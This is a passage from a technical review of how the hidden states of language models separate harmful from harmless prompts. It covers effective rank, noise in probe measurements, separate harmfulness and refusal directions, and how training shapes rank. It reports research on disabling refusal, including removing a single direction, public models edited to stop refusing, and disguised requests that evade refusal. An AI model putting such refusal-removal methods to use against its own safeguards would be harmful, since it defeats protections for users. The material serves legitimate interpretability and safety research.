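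This test can show that the groups differ, but not that the difference is large. With 500 prompts per group, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The layer-by-layer tests were significant in all sixteen models that Lee and colleagues ranked on raw prompts, so they don't help rank those models. The test can also miss a real difference along a direction with little variance. Suppose the groups are one standard deviation apart along a direction that holds 0.01% of the variance. With 1,000 prompts, the gap is 16 times its standard error along that direction, but it adds only 0.025 to F, which averages about 1 when there is no difference. This could happen in hidden states with massive activations, where one direction can hold over 99% of the variance.

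### Why separation and effective rank can disagree

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts form two equal clusters in 100 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction. If the cluster centres are s apart, each lies s/2 from the overall mean, which adds s²/4 to the variance along the line between them. The covariance matrix of all the prompts then has one eigenvalue of λ = 1 + s²/4 and 99 eigenvalues of 1. With T = 99 + λ for their total, the covariance effective rank simplifies to

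$$r_{\mathrm{cov}}=T\,\lambda^{-\lambda/T}$$

When s is 0, the effective rank is 100. When s is 4, λ is 5 and the effective rank is still 96, although a threshold along this direction would classify nearly 98% of prompts correctly. When s is 20, λ is 101, the direction between the clusters accounts for half of the variance, and the effective rank drops to 19. Effective rank therefore changes little as the groups go from mixed to almost fully separate, and falls steeply only once further separation barely improves classification.

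Effective rank can also fall with no change in separation. If the clusters stay 4 apart but 89 of the other 99 directions lose all their variance, the effective rank drops from 96 to 9. A drop in effective rank after safety training could therefore mean that the training pushed harmful and harmless requests far apart, removed variation unrelated to harm, or both. Determining which happened requires measuring both separation and effective rank.

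### How much separation comes from noise

Researchers often use the difference of means to choose a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then measure the separation on those same prompts. This would give a positive result even if the labels were meaningless, which is a problem when comparing models.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose both groups consist of n independent prompts from the same Gaussian cloud, with covariance matrix Σ and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The two sample means will still differ by some random vector δ. Each mean has covariance Σ/n, so δ has covariance 2Σ/n, and its average squared length is

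$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2\approx\frac{2}{n}\sum_i\lambda_i$$

This is the squared gap, because the chosen direction points along δ. The variance within the groups along that direction is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the squared separation:

$$\text{separation}^2\approx\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{PR}}{n}$$

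PR is the participation ratio of the cloud within one class. With a PR of 50 and 16 prompts per class, noise alone produces a squared separation of 6.25, or a separation of 2.5.

| Participation ratio | 16 prompts per class | 100 per class | 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A model's noise floor depends on its participation ratio. With 16 independent prompts per class, a model with a participation ratio of 200 would show a separation of about 5, and a model with a ratio of 10 would show about 1.1, even if neither distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. Choosing the layer with the highest score, as Messenger does, raises the floor further, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that noise has inflated.

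The standard remedy is to fit the direction on some prompts and measure separation on others. If the labels are arbitrary, the held-out gap is positive as often as negative and averages zero. This requires researchers to keep the gap's sign and to choose the layer without looking at the held-out prompts.

When the classes really differ, separation on held-out prompts tends to be too low, because noise tilts the fitted direction away from the true one. Suppose the true separation is 4 and the variance is equal in 50 dimensions. With 16 prompts per class, the measured separation would be about 4.7 on the fitting prompts and about 3.4 on new ones. With 500 per class, both figures would be within 0.03 of 4. Lee and colleagues fitted their contrastive direction on half of their 1,000 prompts and tested it on the other half. Across fourteen models, the separation was on average only 0.07 higher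 on the fitting half, so noise explains little of their result.

Messenger uses just 16 pairs of prompts and measures separation on the same pairs, which it acknowledges biases the scores upwards. One pair is "How do I build an explosive device at home?" and "How do I build a birdhouse at home?" The formula above does not apply directly, because the two prompts in a pair are not independent. They share most of their words, including the last ones, so their last-token hidden states probably have a lot in common. Whatever they share cancels out of the difference of means but still counts towards the spread within each group. If matched prompts have a correlation of ρ in every direction, the squared noise floor is multiplied by 1 − ρ. For a participation ratio of 50 and a correlation of 0.9, the floor drops from 2.5 to 0.8.

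This probably explains why the two base models in Messenger's study score only 0.48 and 0.69, well under the floor for independent prompts. Swapping the harmful and harmless labels within randomly chosen pairs, then repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, gives a better floor for paired data. Sixteen pairs allow 65,536 relabellings, and the method requires no assumptions about Gaussian clouds or participation ratios.

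### Topic and writing style

Held-out prompts remove noise but not systematic differences between the collections they came from. AdvBench requests all end in a full stop, whereas only about 0.1% of Alpaca instructions end in punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone distinguishes the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed the punctuation before measuring anything. The difference is a particular problem for last-token measurements on raw prompts, because the last token of every AdvBench request would be the full stop. Lee and colleagues took 200 of their 500 harmful prompts from AdvBench and half of their harmless ones from Alpaca. Their matching by length does not remove the punctuation difference, which may account for some of the separation they found.

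In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how much probes depend on such cues. Their probes classified last-token hidden states from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, and were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases and uses no language model, was nearly as accurate, mostly exceeding 95%.

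They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these sentences as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the style of the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about how harmful requests in these collections are phrased.

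The hidden states may still contain information about harm, because a probe trained on data where style and harm coincide can score well using style alone. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca prompts without their final punctuation, then tested them on two other harmful collections. The average AUROC was at least 0.96, even when the harmless prompts sounded dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". Llorente-Saguer's earlier *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones with aggressive wording in all six models tested. However, the harmful and harmless prompts in these tests still came from different collections, so differences in style may have raised the scores.

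Wang and colleagues also found that probes trained on Alpaca and a collection of harmful requests called ForbiddenQuestions recognised at most 15% of AdvBench requests as harmful, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. The likely reason is that AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of commands, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would misclassify most of AdvBench. A shift in all the scores could also greatly reduce accuracy without changing AUROC, because only accuracy depends on the threshold.

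Matched pairs are a more direct solution, but researchers match different things. Messenger pairs a question about poisoning someone with one about seasoning a steak, which has the same grammar but a different topic. *The Safety Operator* (2026) keeps the topic similar instead. It uses 100 pairs from JailbreakBench and adds 200 written by a language model, in which both prompts share their main topic words but the harmless one has an educational, creative or ambiguous framing. This controls for topic better than Messenger's approach does, but it controls for style less well.

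Close matching makes some of the harmless prompts borderline, and models refuse about 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts in *The Safety Operator*. Suppose that refused and answered prompts form two clusters 4 standard deviations apart, and that a fifth of the prompts labelled harmless fall in the refused cluster. The gap between the labelled groups then shrinks to 3.2, and because the harmless group is also more spread out, the measured separation falls to 2.1. Scores from easy and matched prompt sets are therefore not comparable, since the same model could score 4 on one and 2.1 on the other.

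### Harmfulness and refusal

Even with perfect matching, a gap between the representations of harmful and harmless requests could reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal. The two usually occur together in a chat model, but several experiments have separated them.

Llorente-Saguer measured publicly available copies of chat models that other people had edited to remove refusals. The AUROC for harmful requests was within 0.003 of the original models' scores, and the base models scored almost as high. So a model can separate the two kinds of request very well without refusing either. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that adjust how much computation each token receives, a probe at layer 16 identified prompts as harmful, but a single decision at a later layer changed the response from a refusal to a harmful answer. This happened for only six combinations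 of prompt and layer, but they show that the information can be present without determining the response.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures refusal by converting intermediate hidden states into scores for the next token, without using a harmful-versus-harmless direction. It compares the scores of words that typically begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant answers. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The paper calculates how much each of these parts shifts the balance towards refusal, and how much larger that shift is for harmful prompts.

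One study compared base and chat versions of 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base versions, and post-training did not consistently improve their AUROC, so a high separation score may reflect something the model learned in pretraining. The MLPs' push towards refusal, however, was stronger in the chat version of all 18 models. Formatting could explain some of this increase, because only the chat versions received a chat template, but the increase persisted in all six pairs that the researchers retested with identical inputs.

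Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, located the harmfulness signal at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers. They examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. These prompts clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction but by whether the model answered or refused at the end of the whole prompt, where the answered harmful requests lay among the answered harmless ones.

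To test the directions causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless instruction asking whether it could cause harm. Normally the models answered "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction did not. The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not, because "No" is itself a typical refusal word. In a discussion of the paper, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making such words more likely.

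*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces both directions through the layers. It computes the same difference of means at each of the two tokens, using 300 harmful AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations. It then compares the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity peaks around layer 12 of 32 and is lowest between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it has no strong peak in the middle layers, staying between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rising at the last layer.

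Low similarity between the two directions is limited evidence that they represent separate concepts. The prompts and labels are the same for both directions, and only the token differs, so some of the angle may come from how the model represents different tokens. Llorente-Saguer likewise found directions 73 degrees apart after changing only how the hidden states were pooled over tokens. Two unrelated vectors drawn from a centred cloud with participation ratio PR have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√PR, which is 0.14 for a participation ratio of 50, so Qwen's values could be no different from those of two random directions. The angle alone would not justify the names "harmfulness" and "refusal", but the behaviour of Zhao and colleagues' mismatched prompts does.

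Chua and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first 32 tokens of the response. Here the harmfulness direction runs from harmless answers to harmful answers, and the refusal direction from harmful answers to refusals. Between layers 12 and 27, their cosine similarity falls from 0.45 to 0.27 in Llama but rises from 0.42 to 0.69 in Qwen. These values should be compared with −0.5, the similarity if the three kinds of response were equally far from one another, rather than with zero. Even Llama's 0.27 means that refusals lie farther along the harmfulness direction than harmful answers do.

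They then added Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3 14B. In all five families, they reported that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ during the response, and that each direction points roughly the same way in the prompt as in the response. But they chose the layer to examine in each model using a score that is higher when these two patterns are stronger, so some of the agreement between families comes from that choice. The score also increases with the angle between the two directions in the prompt, but this angle still varied between models. The directions were most distinct in Llama and Gemma and overlapped more in Mistral and Qwen. Elsewhere, the paper describes Qwen's prompt directions as well separated, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

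The refusal direction also does not always predict whether the model will refuse. Llama answered some harmful requests that an attacker had disguised by rewording, even though they scored high on the refusal direction. These requests scored low on the harmfulness direction. Requests disguised as computer code scored low on both.

HARC is a fine-tuning method that trains a model so that harmful requests score high on both directions. It reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Llama from 43% to 9%, compared with 16% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The difference in needless refusals was larger, with the HARC model refusing 3.5% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts and the ordinarily fine-tuned model refusing 24%. This suggests that the two directions are useful for controlling the model's behaviour, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because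 HARC also penalises changes to the model's responses to harmless prompts and the ordinary fine-tuning did not.

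## Effective rank on ordinary text across families and training stages

Two chat models may differ in effective rank on harmful requests simply because they differ on all text. Measurements on web pages, general instructions and exam questions show how much effective rank varies between model families and during training. They are also relevant to the assumption, carried over from image networks, that a higher rank means a better model.

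### Similar scores, different ranks

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured eight chat models on 100 texts from Alpaca. Five were Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the others were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.2. The researchers gave each model the first 20 tokens of every text, then the first 30, and so on up to 150. At each length they pooled the last-layer vectors of all the tokens, computed the covariance effective rank and the participation ratio, and divided each by its highest possible value. A model's score is its maximum over these lengths.

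Models with nearly the same benchmark results often had different ranks. Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did about equally well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but Qwen's effective rank and participation ratio were much lower. The two Llama models were 0.2 percentage points apart on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and the smaller one had the higher rank. On all three text collections, Llama 3.2 3B had the highest effective rank of the eight models and Qwen 2.5 14B the lowest.

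If anything, higher rank went with lower benchmark scores. The researchers correlated effective rank, participation ratio and the model's uncertainty about the next token with scores on three benchmarks. All nine correlations were negative, from −0.32 to −0.75, but only one was statistically significant, and it involved uncertainty rather than rank. Eight models are too few to settle the question, because a correlation of −0.7 among eight data points is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.94 to about zero.

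Dividing by the maximum could also produce negative correlations by itself. In the earlier power-law example, the effective rank was 18% of the maximum for 1,024 eigenvalues and 11% for 4,096. Larger models are usually wider and usually score better, so the scaled rank would fall as scores rise even if every model's spectrum had the same shape.

The closest link to performance was on a test designed by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which a model continues a sequence such as DYDYDY. Scores correlated with effective rank at −0.71 and with participation ratio at −0.79, and adjusting for model size did not weaken either correlation. The researchers suggest that compact representations help a model find the rule behind a sequence. However, the three Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or more all had low participation ratios, and Alibaba trained them on data that included a lot of mathematics,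 coding and logic, so differences in training data between families could produce the same correlation. On an existing test of closing brackets correctly, the correlation with effective rank was −0.69 before adjusting for size and −0.55 after, and neither was significant.

The order of the models was fairly stable. Using 100 texts gave almost the same order as using 1,000, but with only ten texts, the order by participation ratio was unrelated to the order with 1,000. Ranking the models by their minimum effective rank over the text lengths, instead of their maximum, partly reversed the order, with a correlation of −0.31 between the two orders.

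### The dip in the middle layers

The same eight models looked more alike when Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the measurements layer by layer. In every model, effective rank and participation ratio were very low in the middle of the network and rose in the last layers. In the early layers, the Qwen models had high values, especially the smallest ones, while the Llama and Mistral models were already near the minimum.

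In the middle layers, both measures were at their lowest possible value in all eight models, so nearly all the variance lay along one direction. Massive activations like those in Qwen3-0.6B are a likely cause. Because every model reached the minimum, the dip does not distinguish the families by how much they compress their representations.

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found a similar profile in a different kind of cloud. Instead of pooling many texts, Eliasof took one multiple-choice question at a time and stacked the vectors of its T tokens in a matrix. If H̃ is this matrix after subtracting the mean token vector, and d is the length of each vector, the token covariance map is

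$$C=\frac{1}{d}\,\tilde H\tilde H^{\top}$$

This matrix has one row and one column per token. An entry is large and positive when two tokens' vectors deviate strongly from the mean in similar directions. The matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the usual covariance matrix between coordinates, apart from a constant factor, so its effective rank equals the covariance effective rank computed from the question's tokens alone. Diff-eRank used nearly the same quantity.

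Eliasof ran 14 models from four families (Qwen, Mistral, SmolLM and Pythia) on 12 benchmarks, using up to 120 questions from each. EleutherAI, a research group, trained the Pythia models at many sizes on the same data and released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In all 14 models, effective rank started high, fell to a minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose towards the last layer.

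Mistral's high starting point seems to conflict with the low early values that Chakraborty and colleagues found. This may be partly because Eliasof's averages cover only five depths, spaced a quarter of the network apart. A rank that collapsed within the first few layers would look the same as one that fell gradually over the first quarter. The two studies also used different versions of Mistral 7B and different clouds.

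Eliasof interprets the profile as the model compressing the question and then comparing the answers. The model's preference for one answer became clear only well after the dip, and by the last layers the covariance between answer options depended on the type of question. Eliasof also intervened on one layer at a time, keeping only the strongest quarter or half of the token directions. Doing this at the dip disturbed the later pattern among the answers more than doing it three layers earlier or later. This is some evidence that the dip matters to the computation. But a single token with an extremely long vector would also push the effective rank towards 1, even if the model had not compressed the other tokens.

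The depth profile was flat before training, so models acquire the dip during training rather than automatically from stacking layers. Pythia models also have the dip, although they had no safety training, so a dip on harmful prompts is not evidence of a safety mechanism in the middle layers.

### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked the last layer through pretraining in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 sequences of web text through the model and computed the covariance effective rank of the last-token vectors. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

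The effective rank first fell during learning-rate warmup. An OLMo 2 checkpoint from this period produces repetitive text that ignores the context. The rank then grew to two or three times its previous value, before shrinking as variance became concentrated in directions that were already strong. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it rose and fell again late in training. Li and colleagues found the same phases in the intermediate layers, and with other texts, sequence lengths and sample sizes.

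To find out what the models were learning, the researchers compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup method. The method finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that stretch was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases, so the method mostly captures short phrases. Pythia's agreement with it grew while the rank was rising, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or dipped slightly. Most of the improvement in Pythia's TriviaQA answers came afterwards, while the rank was falling.

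Accuracy on SciQ, the science questions used in the test of removing high-variance directions, improved in both phases. In each of six models, checkpoints with higher accuracy tended to have lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. This evidence is weaker than the very small p-values would normally indicate, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model and anything else that declined late in pretraining would also correlate negatively with accuracy.

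Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies an input by one matrix to get a short list of features, then multiplies the features by a second matrix to get a score for each token. Gradient descent trains both matrices on the usual next-token loss. Under simplifying assumptions, the singular values σᵢ of the features change in proportion to their current size:

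$$\left|\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}\right|\propto\sigma_i$$

Directions that are already strong therefore tend to change fastest. The model separates frequent tokens first, and the features spread out as its predictions for those tokens become more confident. Rare tokens come later, when no unused directions are left. The model encodes them mostly along the strong directions, and the rank falls.

The final fall happened only when some tokens were more common than others and there were fewer features than tokens. Real language models meet both conditions, since their token frequencies are very uneven and their vocabularies are much larger than their hidden dimension. The fall also disappeared when squared error replaced the next-token loss. However, the small model has a linear feature extractor and inputs that do not interfere with one another, so it suggests a possible mechanism but does not prove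 that large models work this way.

These phases affect comparisons between families because a base model's rank depends partly on when its developer stopped pretraining. Two developers could use the same architecture and data, stop at different points, and release base models with quite different ranks.

### Post-training can move rank in either direction

Li and colleagues then studied Tulu 3.1 8B, a later version of Tulu 3 with the same Llama 3.1 base. They reran SFT and DPO with Ai2's published code and settings to get intermediate checkpoints, and measured effective rank on web text. It rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

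They suggest that SFT raises the rank because the model is memorising particular instructions and responses, which would help on similar prompts and hurt on others. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Starting from a later checkpoint gave a lower loss on held-out conversations from that dataset, but a flat or slightly higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different instruction set.

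They also fine-tuned copies of the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two versions. The version trained on Anthropic's data won 14% of comparisons when both started from an early checkpoint and 9% when both started from a late one. Longer pretraining apparently made the models more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. The later checkpoints also had higher effective ranks, but they differed from the earlier ones in many other ways, so the experiment does not show that rank caused the greater sensitivity.

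The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, which trains a network to tell a correct match from an incorrect one. Contrastive training raises the rank of image networks, and by analogy Li and colleagues expect DPO to raise the rank of language models.

RLVR came with a narrower range of solutions. The researchers tested this on AMC 23, a set of competition mathematics problems, using a score called pass@k. It estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem c times in N attempts, then for that problem

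$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

Li and colleagues used 512 attempts per problem. A problem that a model solves in only two of them scores 6% at k = 16 but 75% at k = 256, so the k = 256 score gives much more credit for rare successes. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than its DPO starting point at k = 16 and lower at k = 256. It had become more reliable but had lost some of the solutions it used to find occasionally.

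Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a higher effective rank helps a model explore. The evidence is thin, because rank and pass@256 both fell over a single sequence of training, and any two quantities that fell together would appear related. The rank also describes how hidden states differ between web texts, whereas pass@256 depends on how much a model's answers to one problem vary.

SFT does not always raise effective rank either. In Wang's experiments, the covariance effective rank at the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B fell from 192 in the unmodified model to 175 after 1,000 steps of normal fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of general instructions. Wang used a different model and dataset from the Tulu 3.1 run and prepared the hidden states differently, and any of these differences could explain why the rank fell. The rise in the Tulu 3.1 run may therefore not occur with other recipes.

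### Batch size and weight decay

Developers also choose numerical settings that their reports often leave out. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models to see what these settings do. They trained 18 variants at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings.

They mainly measured the unembedding matrix, which multiplies the last hidden state to give every token in the vocabulary a score. They applied Roy and Vetterli's formula to the matrix's singular values and divided the result by the maximum. Because this is a rank of weights, it is not comparable with the ranks of hidden states.

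| Change in training | Rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Depends on model size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | Rises | Rises |
| More training tokens | Rises | Falls |

Batch size is the number of sequences the model processes before each update. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that with small batches, frequent tokens dominate the updates and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average over more tokens and keep the rank up, but beyond a certain size they no longer improve the loss. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every update, which keeps any one direction from dominating. The smallest models did best with weak decay, even though it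 lowered their rank.

In the comparison of token counts, the researchers raised the batch size from 32 to 512 as the training text grew from 8 to 128 billion tokens, to keep the number of updates similar. Larger batches may therefore explain some or all of the increase in rank.

The last layer's hidden states responded differently. Batch size barely changed their effective rank, but stronger weight decay increased it. Ending training with a higher learning rate reduced the rank of the hidden states and increased that of the unembedding matrix. If a paper reports only one of these ranks, readers can therefore infer little about the other.

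Across all 108 models, a higher unembedding rank went with a lower loss (correlation −0.70), while a higher hidden-state rank went with a higher loss (0.77). After Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for all the training settings, the correlations were −0.13 and −0.12, and neither was statistically significant. A simple linear adjustment for model size and number of tokens alone reduced the hidden-state correlation to −0.01, but an adjustment based on a scaling law left it at 0.73.

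There were also many individual exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the unembedding rank varied from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Adding either rank to a statistical model that included size, computation and token count increased the explained variance in loss by less than one percentage point.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and batch size affected rank less in the larger ones, so the results do not show how much it would matter at 8 billion parameters. They are still a reason not to assume that a difference between Llama and Qwen comes from their data or post-training.

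### Damage that raises the rank

Wang damaged models on purpose to see whether the rank would fall. All runs started from Qwen3-0.6B and lasted 1,000 steps, with three random seeds for each kind of training. The normal runs used the Dolly instructions. The most destructive runs trained on only eight Dolly examples, repeated. Other runs used fifteen times the normal learning rate, or only one type of question. Wang then measured the loss and the last layer's geometry on 256 Dolly texts that no run had trained on.

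| Fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.53 | 174.8 |
| One type of question | 2.59 | 179.4 |
| Fifteen times the learning rate | 3.15 | 183.2 |
| Eight examples, repeated | 4.43 | 329.2 |

Repeating eight examples raised the loss by 75%. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token was about 8% in the normal models and about 1% in the damaged ones. Choosing models by higher rank would have selected the worst ones, because the damaged models had nearly double the covariance effective rank and a higher centred RankMe (878 instead of 813). The difference in covariance effective rank was more than ten times the spread among seeds.

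The variance had spread out. As one model trained on the repeated examples, the total variance grew from 650 to 820 while the largest eigenvalue shrank from 85 to 75, so the strongest direction's share of the variance fell from 13% to 9%. Wang calls this "dispersion", in contrast to collapse, and does not claim to know why overfitting causes it.

Too high a learning rate again lowered centred RankMe, and the 95%-variance rank also fell. The covariance effective rank was below the unmodified model's 192 but slightly higher than after normal training, though the latter difference was within the variation among seeds.

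Wang also fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics at eight times the normal learning rate. Their loss fell from 1.40 to 1.10 on mathematics and rose from 2.58 to 2.98 on Dolly, so they improved at the new task and got worse at an old one. Centred RankMe rose slightly, by 3 to 4 points, alongside both changes.

Finally, Wang tested a training alarm that tracked five geometric measures, including centred RankMe and covariance effective rank, and went off if any of them moved too far in either direction. The alarm caught every damaging run within 60 steps, but it went off before a simple check of the held-out loss in only one of nine tests, and then only 10 steps earlier. It also went off in all three runs of normal training. An alarm that responded only to falling RankMe never went off during training on the repeated examples. For a developer who can measure held-out loss, effective rank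 adds some information about the kind of damage but hardly any extra warning.

### Rank as a sign of quality

Rank is most convincing as a sign of quality at the extremes. A network whose vectors all lie along a few directions has little room to represent differences between inputs, and the repetitive early OLMo 2 checkpoint fits that description. Kulkarni and colleagues found another drawback of very low rank when they quantized their models, which means storing the weights with less precision to save memory. Some of the 4-million-parameter models with extremely low unembedding rank performed well at full precision but much worse after quantization. Most high-rank models lost little performance.

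The smallest Pythia models also seem to support this case. Their loss gets worse late in pretraining, and earlier researchers blamed a fall in the rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia, except for one difference in how its layers use attention. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they trained it on less text with smaller batches, the rank became very low, but the loss still did not deteriorate. Low rank can therefore accompany this failure without being enough to cause it.

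One objection to effective rank is that it counts noise as well as useful distinctions. A model's rank can rise because it has learned to distinguish more kinds of text or because its hidden states have become less orderly. It can fall because the representations have collapsed or because training has removed irrelevant variation. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly argue that very large batches may leave the unembedding matrix with a high rank but little information, like a random matrix.

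On the whole, the evidence is against using rank as a general score. Wang's repeated examples show that a much worse model can have a much higher rank, and in the controlled OLMo-style models, rank predicts little once the training settings are known. Rank is more useful for following one model through training, if the texts, layer and formula stay the same. A large change then shows that training has reorganised the hidden states, but judging whether the change was good requires a second measurement, such as held-out loss or accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise recommend comparing rank only between models with matched training settings.

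Effective rank on web text rose during SFT in Tulu 3.1, so studies of safety training need to measure the same checkpoints on both web text and harmful requests. If rank rose by a similar proportion on both, there would be no reason to attribute the rise on harmful requests to the refusals in the training data.

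## How many dimensions refusal occupies

One direction is enough to control refusal in a range of chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between the models' mean hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding that vector to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

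This result is narrower than the claim that refusal is one-dimensional, because one direction can control refusal without being the only one that would work. The result also does not show how much of the variance in the hidden states lies along that direction.

### Many directions, one effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used an optimiser to search for other directions that control refusal. They looked for "cones", sets of perpendicular directions for which any mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and checked 256 random mixtures from each cone. Each of the five directions in a five-dimensional cone can control refusal alone, so this finding is compatible with the 2024 result. It doesn't show that the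 model normally uses all five, because the optimiser searched for any directions that worked.

The number of directions needed to control a behaviour is a separate question. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define it as the smallest number that can reliably switch the behaviour on and off, beyond which extra directions add little. For harmful requests, one direction was enough in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Three extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, as the cones would suggest.

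They also tested refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the models to decline every request. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals. But the safety directions came from the last token of a prompt, while the directions for these other refusals came from the last token of a written refusal or answer, so the two tests differ in more than the reason for refusing. The failure with five directions also doesn't show that six or ten would succeed.

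*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of prompt that call for a refusal or something like it, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

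Some of that difference could be noise, since each direction came from only 32 prompts per class. With a participation ratio of 50, two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.84 if the true separation were 4, and 0.56 if it were 2. The lower figure is well within the range that Joad and colleagues found. However, the directions also clustered by type, with safety refusals on one side and refusals over missing information or abilities on the other, which noise alone would not produce.

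Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on refusal rates, which rose together for harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied by direction, from citing a policy to asking for more detail. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar split, in which one direction produced refusals based on a lack of knowledge and another produced refusals based on safety. The size of the effect varied by family and was largest in Llama.

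A refusal rate is a single number, which helps reconcile these results. An experiment that only counts refusals can measure how strongly a direction pushes a model towards refusing, but it can't distinguish between directions that lead to different kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues found more than one dimension because they also compared the directions and read the responses. When they removed the safety direction, refusal rates in the categories unrelated to safety were still roughly 30% to 50%, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

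### Three matrices that can have low rank

Researchers also describe safety training itself as "low-rank". This can refer to any of three matrices.

| Subject | Matrix | Meaning of a low rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | States for harmful prompts, minus the mean for harmless ones | Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in much the same way |
| Change in hidden states | A linear map from states before fine-tuning to states after it, minus the identity | The change depends on only a few features of the original state |
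| Change in weights | A weight matrix after training, minus the same matrix before it | Training altered how the layer responds to only a few patterns in its input |

One of these ranks does little to constrain the others. If training changes a weight matrix by a rank-1 matrix, the output of that matrix can only move along one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Later layers can turn that movement into different changes for different prompts. Training could also alter a weight matrix in thousands of directions and hardly affect how the model processes harmful prompts, if their hidden states have little variance along the input directions that the change acts on.

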